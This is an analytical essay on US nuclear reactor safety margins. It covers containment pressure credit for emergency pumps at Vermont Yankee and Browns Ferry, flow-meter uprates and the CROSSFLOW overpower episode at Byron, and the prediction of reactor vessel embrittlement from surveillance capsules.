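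Combining worst-case assumptions in this way gives an answer that is probably safe, but it does not measure how safe. The best-estimate method does, though its percentages cover only the uncertainties that analysts put into the model. Some of the excess caution in the old methods also protected the plant against effects that nobody had thought of, and an owner who reduces that caution to raise the plant's power gives up some of the protection.

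### Containment pressure and the emergency pumps

The ACRS and the NRC staff disagreed for years about whether an owner's uprate calculation may count on pressure created inside the containment by the accident itself to keep the emergency pumps running.

A pump does not pull water in. Pressure at its inlet has to push the water into it. If that pressure is too low, the water boils inside the pump and forms bubbles, which collapse violently a moment later. This is called cavitation. It reduces the flow and can pit the metal and damage the seals and bearings. As Union of Concerned Scientists' *BWR Containment Overpressure* (2004) explains, designers usually put the pumps below the surface of the suppression pool, so that the height of the water adds to the pressure at the inlet. The pressure available to prevent boiling is:

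pressure above the pool + weight of the water above the pump − friction in the pipes − vapor pressure of the water

Vapor pressure is the pressure below which water boils, and it rises steeply with temperature, from about 8.4 psi at 185°F to about 10.4 psi at 195°F. Suppose that normal air pressure above the pool provides 14.7 psi, the height of the water adds 6 psi, and friction takes away 2 psi. Subtracting the vapor pressure leaves the pump with 10.3 psi at 185°F and 8.3 psi at 195°F. If the pump needs 10 psi, it has enough at 185°F but is 1.7 psi short at 195°F.

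An accident that heats the pool also fills the containment with steam, which raises the pressure above the water. An owner can show that the pump has enough pressure at its inlet by including 1.7 psi of this extra pressure in the calculation. Engineers call this taking credit for the pressure.

The extra pressure would probably be there, but only if the containment did not leak. A plant that relies on containment pressure could lose two barriers, the cladding and the containment, to one leak. The pumps would fail, the fuel would overheat, and radioactive material would escape through the same hole.

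The ACRS raised this problem in the late 1960s. In November 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission issued guidance that designers should assume no increase in containment pressure, but it did not apply the guidance to plants it had already licensed. Exceptions accumulated, and by January 2011, 79 of the 104 operating reactors did not meet the 1970 position (Borchardt, 2011, *Use of Containment Accident Pressure in Analyzing Emergency Core Cooling System*). Sixty of these were pressurized-water reactors, where the water collecting at the bottom of the containment after a pipe break is hotter than 212°F and must be under pressure to stay liquid. The other 19 were boiling-water reactors with the oldest type of containment still in use, and the dispute centered on uprates at such plants.

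### The committee's reasons at Vermont Yankee

Vermont Yankee's license had assumed normal air pressure above the pool. At the higher power, the calculated suction pressure was too low, so Entergy asked to count up to 6 psi of additional pressure there.

The ACRS said it had historically opposed giving such credit as a general practice, but it recommended approval in this case. Avoiding the credit would have required extensive modifications and exposed workers to radiation, and the committee concluded there was no practical alternative. Entergy's deliberately low estimate of the containment pressure was still higher than the credit it requested. The plant also kept its containment full of nitrogen to prevent hydrogen from burning, so a leak would probably show up during normal operation as a loss of gas.

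The NRC staff had also tried more realistic values for some of the pessimistic inputs. In that calculation, the pool stayed cool enough after a pipe break that the pumps did not need the extra pressure.

Four committee members, including the chairman, Graham Wallis, supported approval but found this argument inconclusive. They objected that the staff had removed some of the caution without calculating the uncertainty that replaced it. Assuming the pool starts at its usual temperature gives a lower peak, but the pool will sometimes start warmer. The members wanted a full best-estimate analysis that used probability distributions for the pool temperature and the containment pressure to calculate the probability that the pumps would work. They expected the risk to be very small, "even essentially zero," but thought the staff should demonstrate it.

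I can't answer this objection from the result alone, because a calculation can reach the right conclusion by a method that would fail at another plant.

 The four members made a similar point when they wrote that a complete analysis would set a better precedent for later applications.

### Browns Ferry and the Commission's vote

The next test was Browns Ferry in Alabama, where the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) wanted to uprate three boiling-water reactors. In March 2009 the ACRS recommended that the NRC limit the amount and duration of the credit, and that owners continue to show that they could not practically change equipment to avoid needing it. TVA, which responded in *Browns Ferry*, needed credit in four kinds of accident, from 1.4 psi after a loss of all alternating-current power to 6.1 psi after a severe fire.

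TVA had considered three changes to the plant and judged them all impractical. New heat exchangers would have cost more than $10 million per reactor and would probably have removed the need for credit in the later stages of a pipe break. Protecting a second set of cooling equipment from fire would have removed the need for credit in fires. Lowering the pumps would have removed that need in every accident, but they were already on the lowest floor, so workers would have had to dig through the building's foundation.

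Revised calculations helped TVA's case more. In its 2006 analysis of a pipe break, the containment pressure was briefly too low for some of the pumps. In 2009 TVA removed what it considered excess conservatism, and the shortfall became a 0.7 psi surplus. For an accident in which the control rods fail to insert, the licensing calculation required 1.9 psi of credit, while a best-estimate model required none. An earlier fire analysis relied on operators turning off the containment's coolers within two hours to keep the pressure up. TVA later recalculated that case and found enough pressure with the coolers running.

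The ACRS still objected, and in a February 2011 letter it called the credit "a serious compromise of the independence of the prevention and mitigation functions." It wanted each owner to estimate the risk at its own plant, including the risk from fires, earthquakes and operator errors.

The staff agreed that the credit could make one barrier depend on another. But Borchardt replied that no regulation requires the barriers to be independent, and that other accident analyses already assume an intact containment. The staff also argued that it had no basis for demanding a risk study from every owner, and that its job was to judge whether a proposal was safe, not whether the owner could have met its goal another way.

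The staff had evidence that the containment and the pumps were robust. The NRC cites 217 leak tests at 101 reactors, in which leaks that only a whole-building test could find never exceeded 1.4 times the allowed rate. In the staff's risk study, the pumps lost their suction pressure only when the containment leaked at about 20 times the allowed rate. The study put the added frequency of core damage at less than one in a million per year, as long as any leak would be noticed within a month. Tests at Browns Ferry showed that the pumps kept working with about 60 percent of the suction pressure the manufacturer specified, although they were very noisy and lost some output. This is good evidence about random leaks and short periods of cavitation. However, the risk study left out fires and earthquakes, and an earthquake could break a pipe and damage the containment at the same time.

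The NRC's commissioners voted four to one in March 2011 to side with the staff. NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2011) shows that they disagreed about the meaning of defense in depth, the principle that safety should not rest on a single measure. George Apostolakis, whose reasoning the majority followed, held that it is essentially a reasonable balance between preventing core damage, preventing containment failure and limiting the consequences. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against and supported the committee's demand for plant-specific risk studies. William Magwood voted with the majority but thought the committee had identified real gaps in knowledge, and asked for research on containment leakage and cavitating pumps.

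The committee did get the method changed. The staff's new guidance requires owners to account for uncertainty and margin in these calculations. According to the NRC, the guidance applies only when an owner changes its pump analysis, such as for a power uprate, so plants that already relied on the pressure could continue as before.

TVA submitted a new application for Browns Ferry in September 2015. NRC's *Browns Ferry, Units 1, 2, and 3 Approved Power Uprate Application Information* lists an August 2016 supplement on eliminating the pressure credit, and TVA presented the change to an ACRS subcommittee in May 2017. The NRC approved the uprate in August 2017, raising each reactor's power from 3,458 to 3,952 MWt. TVA had found a way to reach higher power without the credit, eight years after judging the equipment changes impractical. This supports the committee's view that regulators should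 ask about alternatives, which the staff had declined to judge.

### Effects missing from the model

A calculation can overstate a safety margin if it leaves out a relevant effect. NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling and Containment Heat Removal Pumps* (1996) warned owners that several plants had found their pumps' suction pressure might be too low in some design-basis accidents. Some earlier calculations had underestimated friction in the pipes. In other cases, heat exchangers had deteriorated, so the pool would get hotter than the analysis assumed.

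Debris was a larger omission. In 1992 a valve opened by mistake at the Barsebäck plant in Sweden, and the escaping steam tore insulation off nearby pipes. The insulation clogged the strainers that protect the emergency pumps. Research afterward showed that strainers could collect much more debris than engineers had predicted, and US owners of boiling-water reactors installed larger ones. Owners of pressurized-water reactors later did the same, but tests then showed that debris combined with chemicals forming in the water could block the flow considerably more than debris alone.

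A model can also be wrong outside the range where it has been tested. At Vermont Yankee's higher power, the water around the fuel would contain more steam than was covered by the data used to check the fuel calculations. The NRC therefore added 0.02 to the limit that keeps the fuel from drying out, until the fuel's manufacturer could take more measurements. The limit is a minimum ratio of the power at which the fuel would dry out to its actual power, so raising it makes it stricter.

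The same uprate would send steam faster through the dryer, a large metal structure at the top of the reactor vessel that removes water droplets. Entergy calculated that the resulting vibration would not crack the dryer, but the ACRS said the methods were poorly validated. The NRC therefore required Entergy to raise the power in steps and measure the vibration at each one.

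## Gaining power from a more accurate flow meter

A measurement uncertainty recapture uprate, the smallest type of power uprate, uses part of the 2 percent that accident analyses add to the licensed power to allow for measurement error. The owner has to show that a more accurate flow meter justifies a smaller allowance. If the meter reads low, the reactor runs at a higher power than its operators believe.

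### Calculating power from feedwater

Plant staff calculate a reactor's heat output from its feedwater. This is the water that returns from the turbine to the reactor or, in a pressurized-water plant, to the steam generators, where it boils. In simplified form:

heat output = feedwater flow × (energy per kilogram of steam − energy per kilogram of feedwater)

Temperature and pressure readings give the two energy values. In a typical plant, each kilogram of feedwater enters at about 440°F and absorbs about 1.8 megajoules as it heats and boils, so a flow of 1,667 kilograms per second carries away 3,000 MWt. A 1 percent error in the flow changes the calculated power by 30 MWt, while a 1°F error in the feedwater temperature changes it by only about 4 MWt. The calculation's accuracy therefore depends mostly on the flow meter.

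Neutron detectors give operators a continuous reading of power and send signals to the systems that shut the reactor down. But staff regularly calibrate the detectors against the feedwater calculation, so an error in the measured flow carries over to the detectors' readings.

The traditional flow meter is a venturi, a narrowed section of pipe. Water speeds up and loses pressure as it passes through, and the pressure drop indicates the flow. Deposits can build up in the venturi and make it read high, so operators unknowingly hold the reactor below its power limit. Nuclear Engineering International puts the lost output at 0.5 to 3 percent.

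This fouling doesn't affect ultrasonic meters. The Leading Edge Flow Meter, made by Caldon, times pulses of sound along several parallel paths through the water. A pulse travels faster with the current than against it, and the difference in travel time gives the water's speed. Sensia now sells the meter, and its page *nuclear feedwater measurement* gives the accuracy as 0.3 percent, compared with a typical 2 percent.

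CROSSFLOW, a competing meter sold by Westinghouse, sends ultrasound across the pipe at two points. Eddies in the water alter the signal, and a computer measures how long the same pattern takes to appear at the second point. The distance between the points divided by this delay gives the speed of the eddies along the center of the pipe. Water moves more slowly near the wall, so engineers apply a correction factor to get the average speed. The factor is right only if the speed varies across the plant's pipe as they assumed.

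### The 102 percent assumption

The 2 percent allowance dates from the 1974 rules on emergency cooling, which included it to account for "such uncertainties as instrumentation error." In 1999 the NRC exempted the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, which had installed a Caldon meter. The NRC expected more requests, so it changed the rule in June 2000, in a notice published together with the NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2000).

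The agency first had to work out what the 2 percent was for. The words "such as" suggested that it might cover more than instruments. The NRC found no explanation of the figure in the record of the original hearing, but a 1973 staff document linked it to the measurement of power. The agency concluded that the allowance had no other purpose. It also asked the public whether the allowance covered anything else. Four utilities, the industry's trade association and Caldon sent comments. All six supported the change, but their support was weak confirmation because they all stood to benefit.

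In the eCFR text in force in August 2026, *Appendix K to Part 50* still sets 102 percent of licensed power as the default assumption. Owners may now assume less, though never less than 100 percent, if they show that the smaller allowance covers the error in their power measurement.

Suppose an owner has analyzed a 3,000 MWt reactor at 3,060 MWt. With a new meter, the owner can show that the calculated power is accurate to within 0.3 percent. The existing analysis then covers a licensed power of up to 3,060 ÷ 1.003, or about 3,051 MWt.

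| Accuracy of the power measurement | Licensed power (MWt) | Power assumed in the accident analysis (MWt) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 3,000 | 3,060 |
| 0.5 percent | 3,045 | 3,060 |
| 0.3 percent | 3,051 | 3,060 |

Peach Bottom's most recent uprate was this size. It raised the power of the plant's two reactors by 1.6 percent, from 3,951 to 4,016 MWt, according to the NRC's *Issuance of Amendments Re*.

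The uprate does not change the calculated accident, because the analysis assumed 3,060 MWt before the uprate and still does. But the plant's actual power has risen, from most likely near 3,000 MWt to most likely near 3,051 MWt. The NRC estimated that each extra 1 percent of power raises the peak cladding temperature by about 15°F, so in a real pipe break the cladding would peak about 25°F hotter than before the uprate.

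The trade association argued that a plant with a better meter is safer because it is less likely to exceed the analyzed power. The NRC did not accept that this is necessarily true, and said that an uprate may slightly reduce the overall margin. It considered the reduction acceptable because experiments suggested that other cautious assumptions in the old method added hundreds of degrees to the calculated temperature. The owner also has to check that the analyses that do not include a 2 percent allowance still hold at the higher power.

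The owner also has to keep the meter working. If it fails, the plant has to account for the backup instrument's larger error and may have to reduce power.

### Combining the errors

The ACRS supported the rule change in *Revision of Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models," to 10 CFR Part 50* (2000), but it wanted the NRC to say whether an uncertainty of "x%" carried a confidence level, such as 95 percent, and how owners should combine errors in flow and temperature.

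How engineers combine the measurement errors affects how much power an owner gains. Suppose the flow measurement contributes an error of 0.25 percent, and the feedwater temperature and the steam conditions contribute 0.1 percent each. If the errors are independent, engineers can take the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.29 percent. Adding the errors instead gives 0.45 percent, which would make the example reactor's uprate about 5 MWt smaller.

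Independent random errors partly cancel, and averaging many readings reduces them further, but averaging does not reduce a bias, which pushes every reading the same way. In March 2000 the NRC approved the CROSSFLOW meter as able to measure flow to within 0.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, but its later failures mostly involved bias.

### Three years above the limit at Byron

Byron and Braidwood in Illinois each have two pressurized-water reactors of the same design. Their owner, Exelon, began using CROSSFLOW at Braidwood in June 1999 and at Byron in May 2000. It wanted to correct the venturis for fouling so that the reactors could run up to their existing limits, which the industry calls power recovery. It wasn't seeking an uprate at the time.

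The correction factor is the ultrasonic reading divided by the venturi reading. If it is 0.98, operators raise the flow by about 2 percent. This recovers output the plant had been losing if the ultrasonic meter is right, but it puts the reactor about 2 percent above its licensed power if the venturi is right.

The first tests gave a correction of about 2 percent at Byron but only 1 percent at Braidwood, although the techniques were identical. The plants' electrical output also differed in ways that Exelon could not explain. Exelon conducted several reviews from 1999 to 2002 and summarized them in *Byron Thermal Power Measurement* (2003). In February 2002, reviewers called for a more detailed evaluation, partly because of anomalies in how fast Byron was using up its fuel. Byron stopped applying the correction, then resumed after fuel specialists judged the differences to be within the expected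 range. An October 2002 evaluation found no definite cause, and the evaluator disagreed with the plant's conclusion that the meters were accurate enough.

Exelon presented that conclusion to the NRC on January 24, 2003. Eleven days earlier, the NRC's reactor specialists had concluded that Byron and Braidwood were running above their limits, according to a staff chronology in the NRC's *Ultrasonic Flow Meter (UFM) Assessment*. The reactors did not begin reducing power until late August.

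The test that exposed the problem used another CROSSFLOW meter on the main pipe, upstream of where it splits into four lines, each with its own meter. The four flows should add up to the flow in the main pipe. At Byron 1 in August 2003, their sum differed from the main flow by 1.572 percent, although the meters' stated accuracy allowed a difference of at most 0.70 percent. Investigators found that pressure pulses in the piping had contaminated the ultrasonic signals and made the meters read low.

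Exelon then had specialists measure the flow with a radioactive tracer, which does not rely on ultrasound. Kuczynski (2004), in *Licensed Maximum Power Level Exceeded Due to Inaccuracies in Feedwater Ultrasonic Flow*, reported that the meter on the main pipe had also been reading low and that the old venturis were accurate. Exelon had used the main-pipe meter to estimate the overpower, so its early figures were too small.

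| Worst-case overpower (percent) | First reports, August 2003 | Exelon, September 2003 | After the tracer test, March 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byron 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.62 |
| Byron 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.88 |
| Braidwood 1 | None found | None found | 1.07 |
| Braidwood 2 | Up to 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.21 |

The August figures come from the NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 1, 2003* (2003), and the September figures from Exelon's slides in Hills (2003), *Public Meeting to Discuss Operation Above the Licensed Thermal Power Limits*. Exelon had cleared Braidwood 1 because the unit's two sets of ultrasonic meters agreed closely, but both were wrong.

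At Byron 1, the error exceeded the 2 percent allowance. Exelon and Westinghouse re-evaluated the plant's accidents at 102.62 percent of licensed power, plus another 2 percent for measurement error, and found that the results still met every acceptance limit. By the NRC's rule of thumb, the excess would have raised the peak cladding temperature by about 40°F. The NRC later rated the violation as having very low safety significance.

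The NRC was more critical of how Exelon had handled the warning signs. Hills, an NRC branch chief, wrote that the agency was concerned about decisions by Byron's management and that the problem would not have been resolved promptly without its involvement. Kuczynski, Byron's site vice president, cited a "lack of questioning attitude" and the failure to use a diagnostic tool that could have revealed the noise.

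### Fort Calhoun's unused uprate

In January 2004, more than four months after Byron reduced power, the NRC approved an uprate at Fort Calhoun that relied on the same type of meter. The increase was 1.6 percent, from 1,500 to 1,524 MWt. The NRC required the owner to finish installing the new equipment, including control room alarms, before raising power.

The meter had problems during testing, and in February the NRC extended the deadline from 30 to 120 days. In May, Omaha Public Power District's *Notification of Technical Issues Associated with License Amendment No. 225* (2004) reported that the owner and the vendor could not resolve the problems. The NRC restored the old limit on May 14, and the reactor never used the extra 24 MWt. The condition was effective because the owner could not benefit from the uprate until the meter worked. At Byron, by contrast, operators had been using the corrected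 readings for three years before a test showed that they were wrong.

### The NRC's response

Byron's use of the meter had received little outside scrutiny. According to the NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004), 30 US reactors were using CROSSFLOW, 13 for uprates and 17 for power recovery. The agency had reviewed the accuracy calculations for the uprates but not specifically the power recovery installations. Owners could use the meter for power recovery on their own authority under 10 CFR 50.59 because the NRC had already approved the method.

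Westinghouse (2004) argued that the errors came from conditions at particular plants and posed no significant safety concern. It said that the meter worked when qualified staff installed and operated it properly, and that owners could check it against other readings, such as turbine pressure. But when Westinghouse wrote that letter, both reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland were also running above their limits because of CROSSFLOW. They continued to do so until September 2005, while their owner was trying to show that the meter was accurate enough for an uprate.

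The NRC took four years after Byron to act against the meter's general approval. A task group questioned the meter's accuracy in 2004, but the staff did not restart a detailed review until July 2005, and a formal dissent among them delayed publication in 2007. That September the NRC (2007) suspended its approval for new uses, so owners could no longer cite it to support an uprate or a power recovery change. The agency expected existing users to check their meters and correct any problems, but did not require them to report back because it considered the safety significance low. It also re-examined the Caldon meter and found its technical basis sound, with one small question about replacement parts.

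### An independent check of the instrument

The NRC's main objection was that Westinghouse had calibrated CROSSFLOW in a laboratory and assumed that the results would hold in a plant. Lyon (2006) explains in *CROSSFLOW*, a draft of the staff's evaluation, that the laboratory used long pipes in which the flow settles into a predictable pattern. Feedwater pipes in a plant are rarely long enough for this, so the water may still be swirling when it reaches the meter.

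The vendor responded with a procedure for moving the meter along and around the pipe until its reading stopped changing. This showed only that the meter's readings were consistent with each other, and some plants that followed the procedure still exceeded their limits. Another method used one CROSSFLOW meter to calibrate a second, so any error in the first would carry over to the second. Turbine pressure and similar readings are more independent, but Lyon found them too imprecise to confirm an accuracy of 0.5 percent.

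A useful check therefore has to use a different method and be about as accurate as the meter itself. Lyon considered tracer tests and freshly cleaned, calibrated venturis acceptable in principle, if owners included the check's own error in the total error. In one set of tracer tests, the check's error was about as large as the error claimed for CROSSFLOW.

Owners also have to repeat the check, because worn valves, a different combination of pumps or a rougher pipe wall can change the flow pattern. CROSSFLOW's monitoring software could miss such a change. Lyon found that the correction factor could drift by about as much as the claimed error before an alarm sounded, and owners could adjust the alarm settings. In its 2007 decision, the NRC listed as one of the meter's weaknesses that it was not regularly calibrated in the plant against a national standard.

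Byron and Braidwood eventually received measurement uprates in February 2014, using a Caldon meter. Before approving them, the NRC reviewed how Exelon would handle reports of defects in the meter and how it would keep the reactors from exceeding their licensed power.

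## Test specimens and the embrittlement of the reactor vessel

Because the standard toughness test breaks the metal, engineers test samples of similar steel instead of the working reactor vessel. They leave the samples in the reactor for years and then break them in a laboratory. A formula fitted to results from many plants predicts how brittle each vessel will become.

### Why the vessel matters most

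Emergency pumps can keep the fuel covered if a pipe breaks, but perhaps not if the vessel splits open. *Impacts of Embrittlement on Reactor Pressure Vessel Integrity from a Risk-Informed Perspective* (Rudland, Hiser and colleagues, 2022), a report by NRC staff, explains that such a failure goes beyond what the emergency cooling systems must handle, so it is not a design-basis accident. The owner has to show that a rupture is extremely unlikely, not that the plant would survive one. In practice, owners do not replace vessels, which weigh hundreds of tons and sit behind thick concrete in the middle of the containment.

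Warm steel stretches before it breaks. Below a certain temperature it turns brittle, and a crack can run through it almost instantly. Neutrons raise that temperature by knocking atoms out of place and helping copper atoms in the steel gather into tiny clusters. Both changes keep the metal from deforming, so it cracks instead. The welds in many older vessels contain a lot of copper because manufacturers coated the welding wire with it to prevent rust.

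Engineers track the damage with two figures. Fluence is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimeter of the steel. The reference temperature indicates the temperature at which the steel turns brittle. In normal operation the vessel wall is at about 550°F, far above the reference temperature even in an old plant. The danger comes when the wall cools while the vessel is still under pressure.

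### How surveillance capsules work

Before a plant starts up, its owner places several surveillance capsules between the core and the vessel wall. Each contains small bars of vessel steel and weld metal. Most capsules sit closer to the core than the wall does, so they receive neutrons faster. If a capsule receives them three times as fast, its samples reach in 10 years the dose that the wall will reach in 30. In many boiling-water reactors, the capsules receive neutrons more slowly than the wall, so their samples do not show in advance how brittle the wall will become.

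After removing a capsule, the owner sends it to a laboratory for the Charpy test. A pendulum hammer strikes a notched bar about two inches long, and the height of the hammer's swing afterward shows how much energy the bar absorbed. Technicians repeat this at different temperatures to find the temperature at which a bar absorbs 30 foot-pounds. If that temperature was 10°F for the new steel and is 190°F for the irradiated samples, the transition temperature has risen by 180°F. Wires in the capsule also record the neutron dose, which lets the owner check its fluence calculations.

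### The 1988 formula

NRC's *Radiation Embrittlement of Reactor Vessel Materials* (1988), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.99, Revision 2, gives the formula that US owners use:

adjusted reference temperature = initial reference temperature + shift + margin

shift = CF × f^(0.28 − 0.10 log f)

- The initial reference temperature is the value before any irradiation. If nobody measured it, the owner may use the average for that class of material.
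- CF is the chemistry factor in °F, which depends on the copper and nickel in the steel. A weld with 0.6 percent nickel has a factor of 68°F if it contains 0.05 percent copper and 160°F if it contains 0.20 percent.
- f is the fluence in units of 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimeter, counting only neutrons with an energy above 1 million electron volts. The logarithm is to base 10.
- The margin is 2√(σᵢ² + σₛ²), where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the initial value and σₛ that of the shift. The guide sets σₛ at 28°F for welds and 17°F for plates and forgings, but never more than half the shift.

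A hypothetical weld has an initial value of −56°F and a chemistry factor of 180°F. If its standard deviations are 17°F and 28°F, the margin is 65.5°F.

| Fluence (10¹⁹ per cm²) | Fluence factor | Shift (°F) | Adjusted reference temperature (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.19 | 214 | 224 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 232 | 242 |
| 4 | 1.36 | 244 | 254 |
| 6 | 1.44 | 259 | 268 |
| 10 | 1.51 | 272 | 282 |

By this formula, most of the damage comes early. If the weld reached a fluence of 2 × 10¹⁹ in 40 years and 4 × 10¹⁹ in 80, the second 40 years would add only 30°F. The case for running a vessel to 80 years therefore depends heavily on whether the damage slows as the formula predicts.

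### The thermal shock limits

The most dangerous kind of event is pressurized thermal shock, in which cold water suddenly chills the hot inner wall of a pressurized-water reactor's vessel while the pressure is high or rising again. The cold surface tends to shrink, and the resulting stress adds to the stress from the pressure. If the steel is brittle, the combined stress could make an existing flaw grow into a fracture (Federal Register, 2010). The NRC adopted a rule on pressurized thermal shock in July 1985.

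The eCFR gives the rule's screening limits as 270°F for plates, forgings and lengthwise welds, and 300°F for welds that run around the vessel. The limit for lengthwise welds is lower because pressure pulls about twice as hard across them. If the hypothetical weld ran lengthwise, it would reach the 270°F limit at a fluence of about 6.4 × 10¹⁹. An owner who asks to change a license's expiration date must update the assessment, so every renewal involves a new projection.

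The reference temperature also determines the plant's pressure-temperature limits, which are the maximum pressures operators may apply at each temperature while heating or cooling the reactor. These limits apply to every vessel, and they move to higher temperatures as the steel becomes more brittle.

Starting in the 1980s, many owners of vessels close to the thermal shock limits slowed the damage by rearranging their fuel. Heating a vessel well above its operating temperature for several days can restore much of its toughness. Operators have done this in Russia and eastern Europe, but no owner of a US commercial plant has.

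### Using a plant's own samples

Once an owner has at least two credible sets of capsule results, it may use them to adjust the chemistry factor. If samples of the invented weld show a shift of 160°F at a fluence of 1 × 10¹⁹ and 195°F at 2 × 10¹⁹, the best fit gives a chemistry factor of 162°F instead of 180°F. The guide also lets the owner halve the 28°F standard deviation, which cuts the margin from 65.5°F to 44°F. Together, these changes lower the reference temperature at 4 × 10¹⁹ from 254°F to 208°F.

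The owner must use the plant's own test results if they give a higher reference temperature than the general formula. If they give a lower one, the owner may use either.

The 46-degree improvement is based on samples that received no more than half the fluence in question. The fit changes the height of the curve but not its shape, so it can't show whether this steel behaves differently at higher fluence.

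### Yankee Rowe and Palisades

The main problem at Yankee Rowe, the Massachusetts plant that closed while preparing for renewal, was that nobody knew how much copper some of the vessel's important welds contained. Under the 1988 guide, an owner with no chemistry data assumes 0.35 percent copper and 1.0 percent nickel, which gives a weld a chemistry factor of 272°F. If the true figures were 0.20 and 0.6 percent, the factor would be 160°F. The vessel had also run unusually cool, and according to the guide, steel irradiated below 525°F becomes more brittle than the formula predicts.

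The plant shut down in October 1991. To restart it, the owner would have had to inspect the vessel and establish what its welds were made of. The owner announced the plant's permanent closure in February 1992 without doing so. That year, the NRC wrote to reactor owners about vessel integrity in *Reactor Vessel Structural Integrity, 10 CFR 50.54(f) (Generic Letter 92-01, Revision 1)*. Owners' groups later pooled their data on weld chemistry and capsule tests.

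Palisades in Michigan had better data, but by the usual method its welds would have reached the 270°F limit in 2017, before its renewed license expired in 2031. Its owner turned to an alternative rule, 10 CFR 50.61a, which the NRC adopted in 2010 after a large study of the risk. This rule allows higher reference temperatures and uses a different formula to predict them. The NRC set the new limits so that, even on a pessimistic estimate, a crack would go through the vessel wall less than once in a million years of operation. To use the rule, the owner must inspect the vessel and show that its flaws are no more numerous or larger than those assumed in the study.

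The NRC allowed Palisades to use the alternative rule in 2015. Opponents objected that the owner relied partly on samples from similar welds at other plants while some of Palisades' own capsules remained untested. Switching rules did not make the steel tougher, but the inspection added evidence about the vessel's flaws that the older rule does not require. The plant closed in 2022, and in 2025 the NRC cleared a new owner to return it to operation with the same vessel.

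### An unexpected result in Belgium

In 2012, ultrasonic inspections found thousands of small flaws in the vessels of two Belgian reactors, Doel 3 and Tihange 2. Hydrogen trapped in the steel had caused them during forging in the 1970s. The flaws lay nearly parallel to the surface, so pressure does little to open them. The regulator let both reactors restart in 2013.

The capsules at the two plants contained no steel with such flaws, so the owner, Electrabel, irradiated samples from a rejected French steam generator part with similar flaws. The samples became considerably more brittle than the formulas predicted, and Electrabel shut both reactors down again in March 2014. Later tests on a flawed German forging did not show the same effect. Electrabel and its reviewers concluded that the French steel was unusual and that the flaws had not caused the extra embrittlement. Electrabel still allowed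 for the extra embrittlement in its calculations, and the regulator approved a restart in November 2015.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a small number of substitute materials, and nobody fully explained the French result. The allowance was a sensible response. A substitute sample may be more brittle than the vessel, as it probably was here, or less brittle, in which case the owner would think the vessel is tougher than it is.

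Rudland and colleagues list this type of flaw among several vessel problems of the previous decade. NRC staff had judged that each posed a low risk in general but had not studied them in combination. They did not expect a combination to change that general conclusion, though they thought it could matter at a particular plant.

### Where the formula falls short

The 1988 formula is based on 177 measurements, which were all the relevant data available at the time, and few of them came from steel with a high fluence. The NRC had a draft revision by 2007, and *Review of Technical Basis for Revision of Regulatory Guide 1.99* (Was, 2007) assessed it that year. Plant owners still use the 1988 version.

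Rudland and colleagues tested the formula against a much larger set of 1,878 capsule measurements from 13 countries. The formula begins to underpredict embrittlement at a fluence of about 3 × 10¹⁹, and the error becomes statistically significant at 6 × 10¹⁹. The evidence is clear for plates and forgings, but there are too few high-fluence results for welds to draw a conclusion. About 19 percent of the measurements fell more than two standard deviations from the prediction, compared with the roughly 5 percent expected if the stated uncertainty were right.

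| Fluence (per cm²) | Share of US pressurized-water reactors expected to exceed it within 80 years |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁹ | 60 percent |
| 6 × 10¹⁹ | 25 percent |
| 8 × 10¹⁹ | 10 percent |

Half would pass 6 × 10¹⁹ within 100 years, the operating life that some plants could reach under the NRC's proposed 40-year renewals.

The cause is the shape of the curve, which flattens above a fluence of 4 to 6 × 10¹⁹. NRC staff describe this flattening as "non-physical." The fluence factor peaks at about 2.5 × 10²⁰ and then falls, which implies that further irradiation makes the steel tougher. The curve's developers had little data in this range and probably did not expect anyone to use it there.

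A newer formula fits the measurements better. The standards body ASTM International published it in 2015 in *Standard Guide for Predicting Radiation-Induced Transition Temperature Shift in Reactor Vessel Materials*. It accounts for manganese, phosphorus and steel temperature as well as copper, nickel and fluence. NRC staff applied it to 21 reactors, most with high fluence. For the material with the highest reference temperature in each vessel, the new figure was up to about 60°F higher for plates and forgings and 40°F higher for welds. But the figure fell for many welds with a fluence below 4 × 10¹⁹. The newer formula is also fitted to data, so it too may need correcting as more high-fluence results arrive.

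### How much the error matters

The staff found that the risk from pressurized thermal shock stayed below their criterion of one crack through the vessel wall per million years at all 21 reactors after 80 years. They ran the calculation with three embrittlement formulas. For one reactor, the results were 3.7 × 10⁻⁷, 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per year. All three meet the criterion, but the highest is more than 300 times the lowest, so the exact values should not be given much weight.

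The results for ordinary cooldowns were less reassuring. The staff modeled a vessel with a crack a quarter of the way through its wall, cooled as fast as the plant's pressure-temperature limits allow. If the formula had underestimated embrittlement by 20°F or more, the chance that the crack would go through the wall exceeded one in a million. Real cooldowns are gentler, and when the staff modeled 42 that had taken place at pressurized-water reactors, the chance was generally low. Because deep cracks and extreme cooldowns are both rare, the staff expected the overall risk to stay below one in a million per year.

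They were less sure about individual plants, because differences in how manufacturers built the vessels and how owners run them could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. Where an owner has tested samples only at low fluence, the error could exceed 150°F by year 80, and the risk could then exceed the criterion. Testing samples with more exposure would address this, but some owners have been delaying those tests.

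### Postponed capsules

The NRC's rules on capsules rely on an ASTM standard from 1982, when nobody was planning for more than 40 years of operation. Under the standard, an owner removes the last capsule when its fluence is one to two times the peak fluence that the vessel will reach by the end of its life. The owner may then store the capsule without testing it. Some owners have taken "end of life" to mean the end of the current license, so each renewal lets them postpone the removal.

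Since 1997, NRC staff have checked only whether a new capsule withdrawal schedule conforms to the standard, not whether it makes technical sense. Rudland and colleagues describe one plant whose owner has repeatedly postponed withdrawing a capsule that was originally meant to cover 40 years of operation and is now supposed to cover 80. The highest-fluence result from that plant corresponds to about 25 years of operation.

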